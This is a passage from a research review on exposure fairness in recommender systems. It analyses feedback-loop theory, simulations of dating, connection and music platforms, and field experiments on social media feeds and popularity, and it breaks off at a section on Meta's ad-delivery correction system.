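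signal in round *k* = *K*ₚ × *e*(*k*) + *K*ᵢ × (*e*(0) + *e*(1) + … + *e*(*k*))

*e*(*k*) is the difference between the target and the measured total in round *k*, and *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ set the strength of the proportional and integral parts. The sum of the errors keeps changing until they average out to zero, so the controller doesn't leave a lasting gap. Morik and colleagues call FairCo a proportional controller, but its boost is proportional to a running total of past gaps, so it has integral action with respect to the exposure in each round.

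The simplest case in which integral action causes problems has two creators. Suppose a platform wants one post a day and adjusts a setting that favours text at low values and video at high ones. The video maker posts once a day when the setting is above 5 and never when it is below 4. The writer posts once a day when it is below 1 and never when it is above 2. If the setting starts at 10, only the video maker posts, so the error is always zero and the setting never moves. If it starts at −10, the same happens with only the writer posting. The platform meets its target in both cases, but each creator's long-run average is one post a day or none, depending on where the setting starts.

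Fioravanti and colleagues prove that a system cannot be uniquely ergodic if it meets these conditions:

- Each person chooses from a finite set of responses, with probabilities that depend continuously on the signal.
- The controller sees only the total response, averaged over a limited number of recent rounds, and sends everyone the same signal.
- The controller is linear and has integral action.
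- All possible errors are whole multiples of some common unit.

The last condition holds whenever the target, the responses and the averaging weights are rational numbers, as they are on a computer. Suppose every error is a multiple of 0.5. A sum of errors that starts at 0 can then only take values such as 0, 0.5 and 1, while one that starts at 0.2 can only take values such as 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. The two sums never meet, so the system's state always depends on where it started. This dependence may be harmless, because the theorem covers the whole system, including the controller's memory, and doesn't prove that any person's average depends on the start.

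To show that the effect can be large, Fioravanti and colleagues simulated ten people who share a resource, with a target of five users at a time. When the signal is very high, the first five people use the resource 97 per cent of the time and the other five use it 3 per cent of the time. When the signal is very low, the first five use it 2 per cent of the time and the others 98 per cent. The expected number of users is exactly five in both cases. After 1,000 rounds, the controller's starting value still affected how often each of the first five used the resource. An earlier paper, *On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (2017), has a similar example with four people.

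The simulation doesn't show that this dependence on the starting point is permanent. In both ranges the errors average zero, so the signal drifts at random by roughly 0.2 or 0.3 per round. It typically moves less than ten units in 1,000 rounds, but in a much longer run it would eventually cross from the low range to the high one. The example with two creators has no random drift, and the starting point matters permanently.

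Discarding 1 per cent of the controller's accumulated error each round solves the problem in the simulation. Less than 1 per cent of the starting value remains after 500 rounds, but the total settles slightly away from the target.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to FairCo, which measures each group separately and decides the ranking itself. The groups' average exposures become equal relative to merit whatever their starting levels, but FairCo doesn't guarantee this for articles within a group. If exposure makes an article more appealing, an article that gets ahead early may stay ahead while the group's total remains on target. A platform could treat every creator as a separate group, as Morik and colleagues allow, but creators with equal exposure could still get unequal results.

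### Whether fair exposure keeps people on a platform

In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) question exposure targets on dating and recruitment platforms. They argue that people stay because they get matches, and that the number they need varies from person to person. Equal exposure would therefore keep people on the platform only if it happened to give each of them enough matches.

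Their alternative, MRet, estimates how each person's chance of staying rises with their number of matches. When someone opens the app, MRet ranks candidates by how much a match would raise both people's chances of staying. It uses an approximation that assumes each extra match helps less than the one before.

Kishimoto and colleagues compared MRet with FairCo, random lists and a method that maximises matches. They simulated 1,000 people on each side of a platform over 2,000 steps, with five suggestions at a time. MRet kept the most users, although it produced only about 70 per cent as many matches as the match-maximising method. That method kept no more users than random lists did, because its extra matches went mostly to popular people.

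A version of FairCo that ignored merit and gave everyone equal exposure kept slightly more users than the original but fewer than MRet. Changing λ in the original didn't close the gap. Among the users who remained, FairCo and a version of MRet given the true retention curves had spread matches in similar patterns, but MRet had given most people at least as many matches as they needed.

Another simulation used data on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from a Japanese dating platform. Kishimoto and colleagues estimated retention from 60,000 records of how many matches people had in February 2025 and whether they logged in again in March. Matches were rare in these data, so FairCo and random lists often showed people to others who were unlikely to match with them. Both kept far fewer users than the match-maximising method, and MRet again kept the most.

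MRet's advantage is unsurprising, since it maximises the outcome used to score every method in the simulations. FairCo's poor results are more informative, but they also depend on the simulations' assumptions that exposure without a match has no effect on anyone and that old matches count as much as recent ones. In the real data, active users may both get more matches and be more likely to return. If so, extra matches would help less than they do in the simulations. Kishimoto and colleagues did not test MRet on a live platform.

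Both versions of FairCo in the comparison allocate exposure. The version that Morik and colleagues used for news could instead make matches proportional to merit, which would be closer to Zhang and colleagues' earlier conclusion that a platform should equalise whatever makes people leave.

MRet gives priority to the users whose chance of staying would rise most with a match. It isn't designed to make groups equal, and it could increase inequality between them. Suppose one match would raise Ana's chance of staying from 60 to 80 per cent and Ben's from 30 to 35 per cent. MRet would favour Ana, because the match adds 20 percentage points for her and only 5 for him. If most people in one group are like Ben, that group will get fewer matches and may shrink faster.

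## Simulations of recommendation over many rounds

The dating simulations in the previous section counted how many people stayed on a platform. Other simulations track what people gain from exposure, such as connections, plays or followers. A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a result, such as two groups' outcomes diverging under equal exposure. But researchers choose most of the numbers that determine how people respond, so it can't show how strong the effect is on a real platform. Those choices largely explain why gaps keep growing in some simulations while a correction gets easier over time in others.

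### Equal exposure in a connection service

Akpinar and colleagues, three of whom worked at LinkedIn, modeled their simulated service on features such as "People you may know". The service has 650 majority and 350 minority members. At the start, any two majority members have a 4 per cent chance of being connected, any two minority members 3.2 per cent and any mixed pair 2.3 per cent. The average majority member therefore begins with about 34 connections and the average minority member with about 26.

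Over 2,500 steps, members receive lists of 20 suggested contacts. The average number of steps a member waits for a list is

1 / (0.001 + 0.02 × connections / 1,000)

This is 595 steps for someone with 34 connections and 658 for someone with 26. The chance *p* that the viewer connects with a suggested person follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 50 × viewer's connections + 50 × common connections − 5 × similarity + noise

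where the model first rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. The minus sign would make similar people less likely to connect. Akpinar and colleagues describe the opposite, so the last quantity is probably a distance. A suggestion becomes a connection if *p*, adjusted for its place in the list, exceeds 0.5. With this cut-off, a small difference in *p* can decide whether two people connect at all.

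Akpinar and colleagues simulated the service with three ranking methods, running each ten times. The first ranked people only to maximise the viewer's expected benefit. The second also gave the average member of each group equal exposure in every list. The third equalised expected utility, which here means the number of connections the average member of each group could expect from appearing in a list.

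Without intervention, the majority's lead in average connections grew from 30 to 60 per cent. Equal utility slowed this growth a little more than equal exposure did, but neither rule stopped it. By the end, minority members averaged 2.1 more connections under equal exposure than without intervention, and 2.6 more under equal utility. The median gain was one connection under both rules.

The gap can widen under equal exposure because members gain connections in two ways:

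new connections = (times shown to others × chance that this leads to a connection) + (suggestions received × chance that one leads to a connection)

Equal exposure corrects only the first factor, so the majority keeps its advantage in the other three. Equal utility corrects the whole first term. Under equal utility, the majority made up 65.4 per cent of the people who gained a connection by being suggested, almost exactly its share of members. But the second term still favoured the majority. When both people in each new connection are counted, the majority's share was 68.7 per cent, which implies that about 72 per cent of new connections began with a list shown to a majority member.

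Whether inequality grew under equal utility depends partly on the measure used. The starting probabilities give the majority about 70.7 per cent of all connections, counted the same way. If the majority then gets 68.7 per cent of new connections, the difference in average connections widens while the majority's percentage lead shrinks. Akpinar and colleagues report that the majority's share of all connections also rose. This is possible only if most connections formed late in the run, when the majority's share of new ones was above its average.

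Akpinar and colleagues set by hand how strongly network size affects people's behaviour. They point out that someone with a very large network might stop looking for connections and wait for invitations instead.

### What the urn model proves

To explain the simulation, Akpinar and colleagues analyse a simpler process related to the Pólya urn. In a Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so whichever colour is ahead tends to gain more. In their version, one newcomer joins the network at each step and belongs to the minority with probability *r*. The service suggests an existing member with probability proportional to their number of connections. A majority newcomer accepts a majority member with probability *p*₀ and a minority member with probability 1 − *p*₀. For a minority newcomer, these probabilities are *p*₁ for a minority member and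 1 − *p*₁ for a majority member. The service keeps making suggestions until the newcomer has made one connection.

Let α be the minority's share of all connections, with each connection counted once for each person in it. The two groups have the same average number of connections per person when α equals *r*, the minority's share of the population. Avin and colleagues proved in 2020 that, without intervention, the expected value of α approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the initial network.

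For equal exposure, the service first picks a group, choosing the minority with probability *r*, and then picks a member of that group in proportion to connections. Akpinar and colleagues prove that the limit is then

α = ½ (1 + *r* *P*₁₁ − (1 − *r*) *P*₀₀)

*P*₁₁ = *r* *p*₁ / (*r* *p*₁ + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁))

*P*₀₀ = (1 − *r*) *p*₀ / ((1 − *r*) *p*₀ + *r*(1 − *p*₀))

*P*₁₁ is the chance that a minority newcomer ends up connected to a minority member, and *P*₀₀ is the chance that a majority newcomer ends up connected to a majority member. The table shows both models with a minority of 35 per cent.

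| Chance of accepting a suggested person from one's own group, majority / minority | Minority's long-run share of connections without intervention | Minority's long-run share with equal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.5 / 0.9 | 49.2% | 43.4% |

In the second row, equal exposure removes about two fifths of the minority's shortfall. The rest remains because minority newcomers mostly meet majority members. Of every 100 newcomers, about 15 are minority members who connect to the majority, and only 12 are majority members who connect to the minority. The shortfall is smaller in the third row because few people connect with the other group. In the last row, only the minority prefers its own group, and equal exposure reduces the minority's advantage.

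An equal-exposure rule can't create an equal steady state where none existed. If α equals *r*, choosing people in proportion to their connections already picks the minority with probability *r*, so the rule changes nothing. When α differs from *r*, the rule brings α closer to *r* but usually doesn't make them equal.

The third version of the urn does reach equality, using a filter that changes with α. Before showing a majority newcomer a candidate, the service keeps a majority candidate with probability *q*₀₀ and a minority candidate with probability 1 − *q*₀₀. A matching rule applies to minority newcomers. Akpinar and colleagues choose these probabilities so that every newcomer connects to the minority with probability *r*. Their printed formula for *q*₀₀ contains a sign error. Solving the condition again gives

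*q*₀₀ = (1 − *r*) α (1 − *p*₀) / ((1 − *r*) α (1 − *p*₀) + *r*(1 − α) *p*₀)

If its values were limited to between 0 and 1, the printed version would connect majority newcomers only to the minority when α is below *r* and only to the majority when α is above *r*. This would still move α towards *r*, but much more crudely than the theorem describes.

To keep results equal here, the filter must give the minority more exposure than its share of the membership. With both acceptance probabilities at 0.7 and the networks already equal, the minority would get about 41 per cent of all exposure while making up 35 per cent of members. The extra exposure in effect cancels out the newcomers' preference for their own group.

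The urn model also assumes that every newcomer makes exactly one connection from the suggestions they receive, so neither group gains more as viewers. It therefore leaves out the unequal gains that made equal utility fail in the simulation. The proof supports equalising connections only if both groups use their suggestions equally well.

### When the minority gains exposure

The last row of the table resembles a result in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021). They simulated recommendations of whom to follow, without any fairness rule, and found that a minority with enough homophily got more than its share of exposure.

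Their network of 500,000 users came from Tuenti, a former Spanish social network. They divided the users by age, with a cut-off at 16. They then relabelled users and rewired links to make four more versions with different group sizes and levels of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions from among their contacts' contacts and accepted one on average. They measured exposure as the minority's share of all suggestions.

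Fabbri and colleagues define a group's homophily *h* as the share of its links that stay inside the group, minus the group's share of all users. The minority's exposure grew when its *h* was positive and fell slightly below its share of users when *h* was negative. The effect was strongest with two widely used recommendation methods. With the one that learns from patterns in who follows whom, the minority's exposure rose quickly and then levelled off. With the one that follows random paths through the network, exposure was still rising in round 20.

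The starting network explains which group gains exposure. If everyone follows the same number of people and the majority has no preference, a minority that makes up a share *s* of users receives a share *s*(1 + *h*) of all follows. A minority of 10 per cent with an *h* of 0.4 therefore begins with 14 per cent of the follows, while one of 30 per cent with an *h* of −0.25 begins with 22.5 per cent. The recommender then adds to that lead or deficit. In the network that Akpinar and colleagues used, the majority had the lead because it was slightly more homophilic by this measure and had more connections per member.

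Most minority users benefited little when the minority as a whole had an advantage. In the version with a homophilic minority of 10 per cent, the best-connected 1 per cent of minority users received more than three quarters of the group's exposure after five rounds.

Fabbri and colleagues conclude that users' behaviour matters less than the starting network and the choice of recommender, but they tested only a narrow range of behaviour. The simulated users accepted the first suggestion, chose at random, favoured higher-ranked suggestions or mixed these strategies. They did not choose based on group, number of connections or common contacts, two of which drive the widening gap in the connection service. They also formed links only through the recommender.

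It is less clear what determines the size and speed of the effect. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that homophily determines how fast the minority's exposure changes and group size determines how much it changes, but they describe the underlying charts as showing the reverse.

### Music recommendations that become more balanced

Feedback can also help a correction. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) simulated music recommendations for about 112,000 Last.fm users. Women made up 25.4 per cent of the recommended artists, close to their share of past listening, but on average almost seven artists ranked above the first woman in a list, compared with fewer than one above the first man.

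The researchers moved every male artist down by a fixed number of places. They assumed that each user then listened to all of the top ten artists, and they added those plays to the data and retrained the model. After 20 rounds, moving men down seven places had raised women's share of recommendations to almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening. Moving men down 20 places had raised it to more than 6 points above. Average ranking accuracy, measured against users' past listening, fell by 4.9 per cent with the seven-place move and by 15.0 per cent with the 20-place move.

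The rule also had to move fewer artists over time, because the retrained model had begun to recommend more women by itself. This is the main evidence that the correction fed back into the recommendations.

The simulated effect of a small correction can depend on the assumption that listeners play whatever they are recommended. Suppose women artists have 25 per cent of plays, and listeners are 20 per cent less likely to play a recommended artist who is a woman. Women then need 29.4 per cent of recommendations to keep their share of plays. If the model recommends artists in proportion to past plays and a correction adds 2 percentage points to women's share of recommendations, they get only 22.8 per cent of new plays, and the next model will recommend fewer of them. A correction of 6 points raises their share of plays to 26.4 per cent. If listeners treat both groups alike, either correction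 raises women's share.

The differences between the three simulations follow from these assumptions:

| Simulation | Correction | What decides whether people respond | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection service | Equal exposure in every list | Mainly the viewer's connections and common contacts | The difference in average connections grows |
| Whom to follow | None | Position in the list, or chance | A homophilic minority gains exposure |
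| Music | Men moved down in every round | Nothing, because users play all ten artists | The model recommends more women |

The music study also measures only recommendations, while Akpinar and colleagues count the connections that people gain. Judged by recommendations alone, equal exposure worked in the connection service too, because it brought the majority close to its proportional share.

A follow-up, *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024), simulated more varied listeners using data on 78,000 users. Some listeners played everything, some played each artist with a probability of one half, and some worked down the list until they stopped. A fourth group also worked down the list until they stopped, but were 10 per cent more likely to play men. Over five rounds, the choice of re-ranking rule affected women's exposure much more than the listeners' behaviour did, and exposure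 changed little from round to round.

This is a weak test of biased listeners. In the 25 per cent example, a bias of that size would reduce women's exposure by only about 2 percentage points. Each round also adds at most ten artists per user to a listening record that covers eight years, so five rounds may be too few for a small bias to show. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer intend to test stronger biases. Field experiments can measure how real listeners respond, which neither simulation does.

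The follow-up also found that a target of half the places doesn't guarantee anything close to equal exposure. One rule intervened only when women were statistically significantly underrepresented compared with a 50 per cent target. It improved their exposure less than moving one woman to the top of each list. Statistical tests allow large deviations from the target in short lists. At a 5 per cent significance level, for example, a list with two women among ten artists can pass.

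### Why the end of a run can mislead

Comparing simulations only at the end can misrepresent what happened during them. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of purchases on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, using eight kinds of recommender retrained monthly. They varied the adoption rate, meaning the chance that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently.

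Individual diversity fell over the two years at every adoption rate. At the end, users with higher adoption rates had generally spread their choices more evenly, most clearly on Last.fm. Higher adoption mainly meant that users started from a more diverse position, so this difference doesn't show that recommendations broaden people's consumption.

The recommender may not have caused the decline. The adoption rates included zero, at which users ignored the recommendations and drew 40 per cent of their options from their own most frequent choices, 40 per cent from generally popular items and 20 per cent from things they hadn't tried. These assumptions alone could narrow what people consume. Barlacchi and colleagues measure concentration, not equality between groups, but the same caution applies to exposure gaps. If a gap is smaller at the end of a run, a rule could have reduced it early on,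 and it may have been growing again since.

### Early exposure for new creators

Early differences matter most if people rarely change whom they follow. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) models users who all agree on which creators are better. Each user sees one creator at a time and follows them only if they are better than everyone the user already follows. An outcome is fair to the third-best creator, for example, if that creator is among the three most followed.

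Their method shows each pair of creators in both orders to equally large groups of users. With three creators and 600 users, there are six ordered pairs and 100 users per pair. Every user follows the first creator they see, which gives each creator 200 followers. Users follow the second creator only if they are shown a better one than the first. This adds 200 followers for the best creator, 100 for the next and none for the worst, so the totals are 400, 300 and 200. All three creators have equal exposure in both rounds, and their follower counts match the order of quality.

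Equal exposure on average doesn't guarantee every creator a fair outcome. In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, random recommendations gave every creator the same chance of being shown, but the creator who fared worst got a fair outcome in only 58 per cent of runs. Starting with the ordered pairs raised that figure to at least 80 per cent. Users found good creators about as quickly either way.

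The method needs many users if their judgements are unreliable. If users follow the rule 90 per cent of the time, Jaoua and colleagues' formula requires about 22 users per ordered pair of creators for a 95 per cent chance that a comparison puts the better creator ahead. With 100 creators, that is almost 218,000 users.

The advantage also disappears once users have a rating history. Jaoua and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 films, starting from different amounts of real rating data. When they included about 5 per cent of the past ratings, the method did no better than recommending at random or by popularity. With more history, it did worse than recommending by popularity, especially for low-quality films. Equal exposure no longer gives creators the same chances, because a creator gains nothing from being shown to users who already follow someone better.

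Some unfair outcomes become permanent under these assumptions. If everyone follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will ever follow the second-best, whatever the platform shows them. If people followed several similar creators, or sometimes changed their minds, they could still correct the order. Jaoua and colleagues study fairness between individuals, so their results don't establish that two groups of creators would stay equal.

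### When more exposure is unwelcome

In the simulations so far, a person gains from being shown to others or at least loses nothing. In the dating service modeled by Leshchikova and colleagues, a person can lose from being selected, because it means receiving a message from somebody's AI agent. In their survey data, equal contact only slightly reduced the number of successful contacts but gave the less receptive group more unwanted ones. Two of the four authors work at a company, Fleamily, Inc., and two at the University of Notre Dame.

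They prove that this conflict is general. Let *t* be the share of a group that the service contacts and *m*(*t*) the average willingness of those people. The group's unwanted contact per member is

*t* × (1 − *m*(*t*))

If *t* is the same in both groups, unwanted contact is equal only if the people contacted in each group are equally willing on average. Otherwise, to equalise unwanted contact, the service has to contact a smaller share of the less receptive group, which in the survey was women.

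| Share of all users contacted | Women's unwanted contact relative to men's, under equal contact | Women's contact rate relative to men's, under equal unwanted contact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.69 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.91 |

The two aims conflict most when the service contacts few people. The proof holds even if harm is not the exact opposite of benefit. If an unwanted message bothers one group more than the other, the aims can conflict even when both groups are equally willing.

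An exposure gap can also shrink because the service has become worse at choosing people. In another simulation, Leshchikova and colleagues doubled the error in the estimates of women's willingness, and the service picked women who were less willing. Women's contact rate rose from 62 to 90 per cent of men's, but their unwanted contact rose from 73 to 161 per cent of men's.

The researchers also ran the service for 250 rounds in which it learned users' willingness from their responses. With equal contact, women's unwanted contact settled at 1.47 times men's. A rule that aimed for equal unwanted contact brought the overall ratio to 1.03. Its shortfall from the best possible number of successes was only 2.3 per cent larger than the shortfall with no fairness rule.

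All of these figures rely on what people said they would welcome. The simulation also keeps each person's willingness fixed from round 1 to round 250, even if they get unwanted messages, so it leaves out the possibility that repeated messages make people less receptive or drive them away.

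## Field experiments on whether exposure changes later behaviour

Field experiments measure how people respond to exposure, which simulations have to assume. Researchers change what randomly chosen people see on a real platform and compare them with people whose feeds stay the same. The experiments show that exposure changes what people click, follow and post, though often only slightly. None of the experiments described here kept exposure equal between two groups and then tracked demand, so each tests only part of the feedback loop.

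### What people do when a feed changes

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 US Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For about half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The table gives changes in engagement in standard deviations, a unit based on how much users differ from one another.

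| Source of content | Share of views, control group | Share of views, treated group | Change in total clicks and reactions | Change in clicks and reactions per item seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% | +0.11 | −0.06 |

Treated users saw 92 like-minded items on an average day, compared with 143 in the control group. They engaged less with such content in total but were more likely to engage with each item they saw, which offset part of the cut in exposure. Comments and reshares also fell in total but rose per item seen.

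Nyhan and colleagues conclude that changes to the algorithm can't fully counteract people's tendency to seek out congenial content. Selection could also explain the pattern, without any change in users' tastes. The demotion may have mainly removed the least engaging like-minded posts, leaving the ones users were always likely to click on. Facebook would then have had to fill the gaps with opposing posts that it had previously ranked too low to show. Under either explanation, an algorithm that learns from clicks per item would start to favour like-minded content again, working against the correction.

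The like-minded share stayed fairly stable for the three months, except on 2 and 3 November, when a server problem let it rise. This fits the argument that a platform can hold exposure near a chosen level if it acts in every round. But Facebook applied a demotion of fixed strength and wasn't trying to keep exposure equal between two groups.

The results also cast doubt on the assumption, in the news model by Schoeffer and colleagues, that a first reader who doesn't get one side's article gets the other's. On Facebook, like-minded sources lost 17.5 percentage points of users' views, but opposing sources gained only 7.2. The rest went to sources that leaned neither way.

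The researchers also found little sign of an individual loop, in which exposure changes people's opinions. They found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly either, so a less congenial feed didn't noticeably drive people away within three months.

In a later experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) recruited 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension gave most of them one of five alternative rankings, which promoted content such as constructive posts, posts with appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, these rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32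 minutes on X.

The gap between how users felt about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, though users also reported slightly worse experiences. A model of users who leave would therefore need separate estimates for each platform. The increase on X also suggests that moving away from a platform's own ranking doesn't always reduce the time users spend there.

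For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) hid toxic posts from people using Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These people spent less time on the three platforms and more on others, which supports the assumption that participation depends on what a platform shows. The posts they wrote also became less toxic, so what people saw affected what they later produced.

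### Effects that outlast the exposure

Exposure can have a lasting effect through the accounts people choose to follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative content.

Among users who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. By the end, 11.7 per cent of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. 82 per cent of those who switched used X at least as much as before, against 77 per cent of those who stayed. Because of the new follows, even the chronological feed would have shown those who switched about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts.

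Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Users who had started on the algorithmic feed kept following much the same accounts, and their engagement did not fall significantly. A platform that equalises its recommendations therefore still has follow lists shaped by its earlier ones. Similarly, in the user example by De Pasquale and colleagues, equal treatment stops the gap from growing but doesn't close it.

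The evidence for persistence is indirect because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and they acknowledge that these people may differ in ways the survey did not measure. They had data on followed accounts for 2,387 participants, only 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed.

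Equal treatment can also widen a gap if one group responds more strongly. In *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, automated accounts replied to Twitter users, encouraging them to follow the news. The small effects came mostly from people who had already tweeted about politics. Those without an earlier interest did not follow more news accounts or like more political posts. The result resembles that of the simulated connection service, where equal exposure still led to more connections for the majority.

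A laboratory-style experiment came closer to testing a full feedback loop because its ranking adapted to people's choices. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) compares a neutral ranking with one that was personalised and rewarded engagement. The second ranking made audiences more polarised and increased their consumption of ideologically extreme content. This supports the assumption that a learning algorithm can reinforce differences, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of personalisation from that of rewarding engagement.

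### Whether attention makes people post more

Attention may lead creators to post more, or creators who are more active or talented may attract more attention. Huang and Narayanan (2020) explain in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing* that this makes the effect of attention hard to measure without an experiment.

Srinivasan (2023) studied people whose posts went viral, assuming that going viral is partly luck. These people more than doubled their output for a month. Srinivasan also ran a field experiment on Reddit, in which bots added AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts. Three extra comments led people to write 15 per cent more posts, according to figures from the study quoted in Munger's *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*. The effect depended on the quality of the comments.

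In both cases, the first bit of attention mattered most and each further bit added less. This supports the assumption of diminishing returns behind Kiyohara and colleagues' argument for spreading exposure. Under that assumption, the response to exposure helps a less exposed group catch up.

Munger considers such percentages essentially meaningless because platforms change quickly and a "post" is not a stable unit. This is a good reason not to build a model around the 15 per cent figure, but a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, since another experiment on Reddit also found that recognition encourages posting. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* reports a trial that gave Reddit's Gold Award anonymously to posts by 905 users over two months. Recipients then wrote longer and more frequent posts, especially if they were newer members.

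*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* describes an experiment on Twitter that tested exposure rather than awards by showing some users' posts to more people. On average the posts got more engagement, but their writers responded in very different ways. This weakens the assumption that two groups will respond to equal exposure in the same way.

These effects are changes in how much people post. To set an exposure floor like those in De Pasquale and colleagues' example, a platform would also need to know the level of exposure below which creators quit.

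The experiments by Hu, Huang and Zhang come closer to comparing two groups of providers. They worked with a short-video platform to study small creators, who get less traffic than established stars. In one experiment, the platform removed half of the small creators' videos from the pool its algorithm could recommend. The other examined how traffic allocation affects small creators' development. Removing videos can show how much viewers value small creators, but it doesn't test whether small creators and stars would remain equal under an equal-exposure rule.

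### Whether early popularity lasts

Items can also gain demand because people see that others have already chosen them. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this on Music Lab, a website the researchers built. The 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the song and band names. The others were each in one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

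In the first of two experiments, every participant saw the songs in a random arrangement, so each song had the same chance of a good position. Downloads were still more unequal in all eight worlds where participants saw download counts than among participants who saw none. Showing people which songs were popular therefore made downloads more unequal even though the songs had equal exposure on the page.

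In the second experiment, each world listed its songs in order of downloads, and inequality increased further. A sorted list gives popular songs better positions and also makes their popularity more obvious, so the result doesn't separate the effect of exposure from that of social influence.

The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, although the best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded. This supports models in which early chance events affect the long-run outcome. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a quite different pool of participants.

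Early popularity only partly determines later popularity, however. *Leading the Herd astray* describes another online music market, with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed how popular the songs appeared to be. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

Outside the laboratory, the effect can be much smaller. A 2014 study by Arnout van de Rijt and others gave early success to randomly chosen recipients in four settings, including the petition site Change.org. The researchers added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions and left another 100 alone. After two weeks, the first set had gained an average of 2.32 further signatures per petition and the second 1.74, a difference that was not statistically significant.

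Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) describe a later, larger trial in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They posted 400 similar petitions with 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures. Excluding people who signed more than one petition, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 further signatures, while those that started with 59 gained 0.81. This difference was statistically significant, but the effect was not significant when repeat signers were included.

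On these figures, it takes about 150 initial signatures to attract one more. This feedback is so weak that an early lead of 54 signatures grows to only about 54.3. None of the petitions had enough signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, so a higher count could persuade visitors but did not improve a petition's position on the site. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect stronger feedback where popularity also brings exposure, or where people can see that their friends have signed. A rule that equalises exposure would remove the advantage from extra exposure but not the influence of friends.

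Across its four settings, the 2014 study found that early success increased later success but that larger initial advantages added little. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* interprets the effect as a mostly stable multiplier on the rate of success, much as in the Pólya urn. Suppose two creators would each gain 10 followers a month, and an early success raises one creator's rate to 13. That creator's lead grows by 3 followers a month, reaching 30 after ten months, while the ratio of new followers stays at 1.3.

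### When treated users affect everyone else

A simple comparison between treated and untreated people is valid only if treating one person has no effect on another. On a platform it often does, which researchers call interference. Suppose 100 creators each get 100 views, and the platform gives half of them 20 extra views by taking 20 from each of the others. If every 10 views lead to one post, the treated creators now write 12 posts each and the others write 8. The difference between the groups is 4 posts per creator, but the treated creators each write only 2 more than before, and total output hasn't changed.

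Small audience-side trials have the opposite problem, because they barely change creators' incentives. The 23,377 people in the Facebook experiment were about one in 10,000 of the platform's 231 million monthly US users, too few for creators to notice a change in demand. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds did not capture how ranking changes what people produce. Stray and colleagues say their design has the same limitation. They expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their trial did, partly because creators would adapt to the new ranking, but they could not test this.

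Short trials can also miss effects that build up slowly. If feedback increased the ratio between two groups by 1 per cent a month, the change after three months would be only 3 per cent and easy to overlook, but after five years the ratio would be 1.8 times its starting value. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is probably long enough for users to adjust to a new ranking, since industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. That may be true of clicking habits, but creators' careers and the sizes of groups could take longer to settle.

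Separate worlds like those in Music Lab would avoid much of the interference, because what happens in one does not affect the others. Researchers could give two groups equal exposure in some worlds, keep the usual ranking in others, and compare how demand and group sizes change. Such a test would need many people, since Salganik and colleagues needed more than 14,000 participants for two experiments with eight worlds each. Each of those participants took part only once. To find out who stays, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years.

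## A deployed system: Meta's correction of ad delivery

Around the start of 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began adjusting who sees housing ads across the United States. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it, then changes the ad's bids to narrow the difference. It measures exposure by impressions, the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen.

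### Why Meta built it

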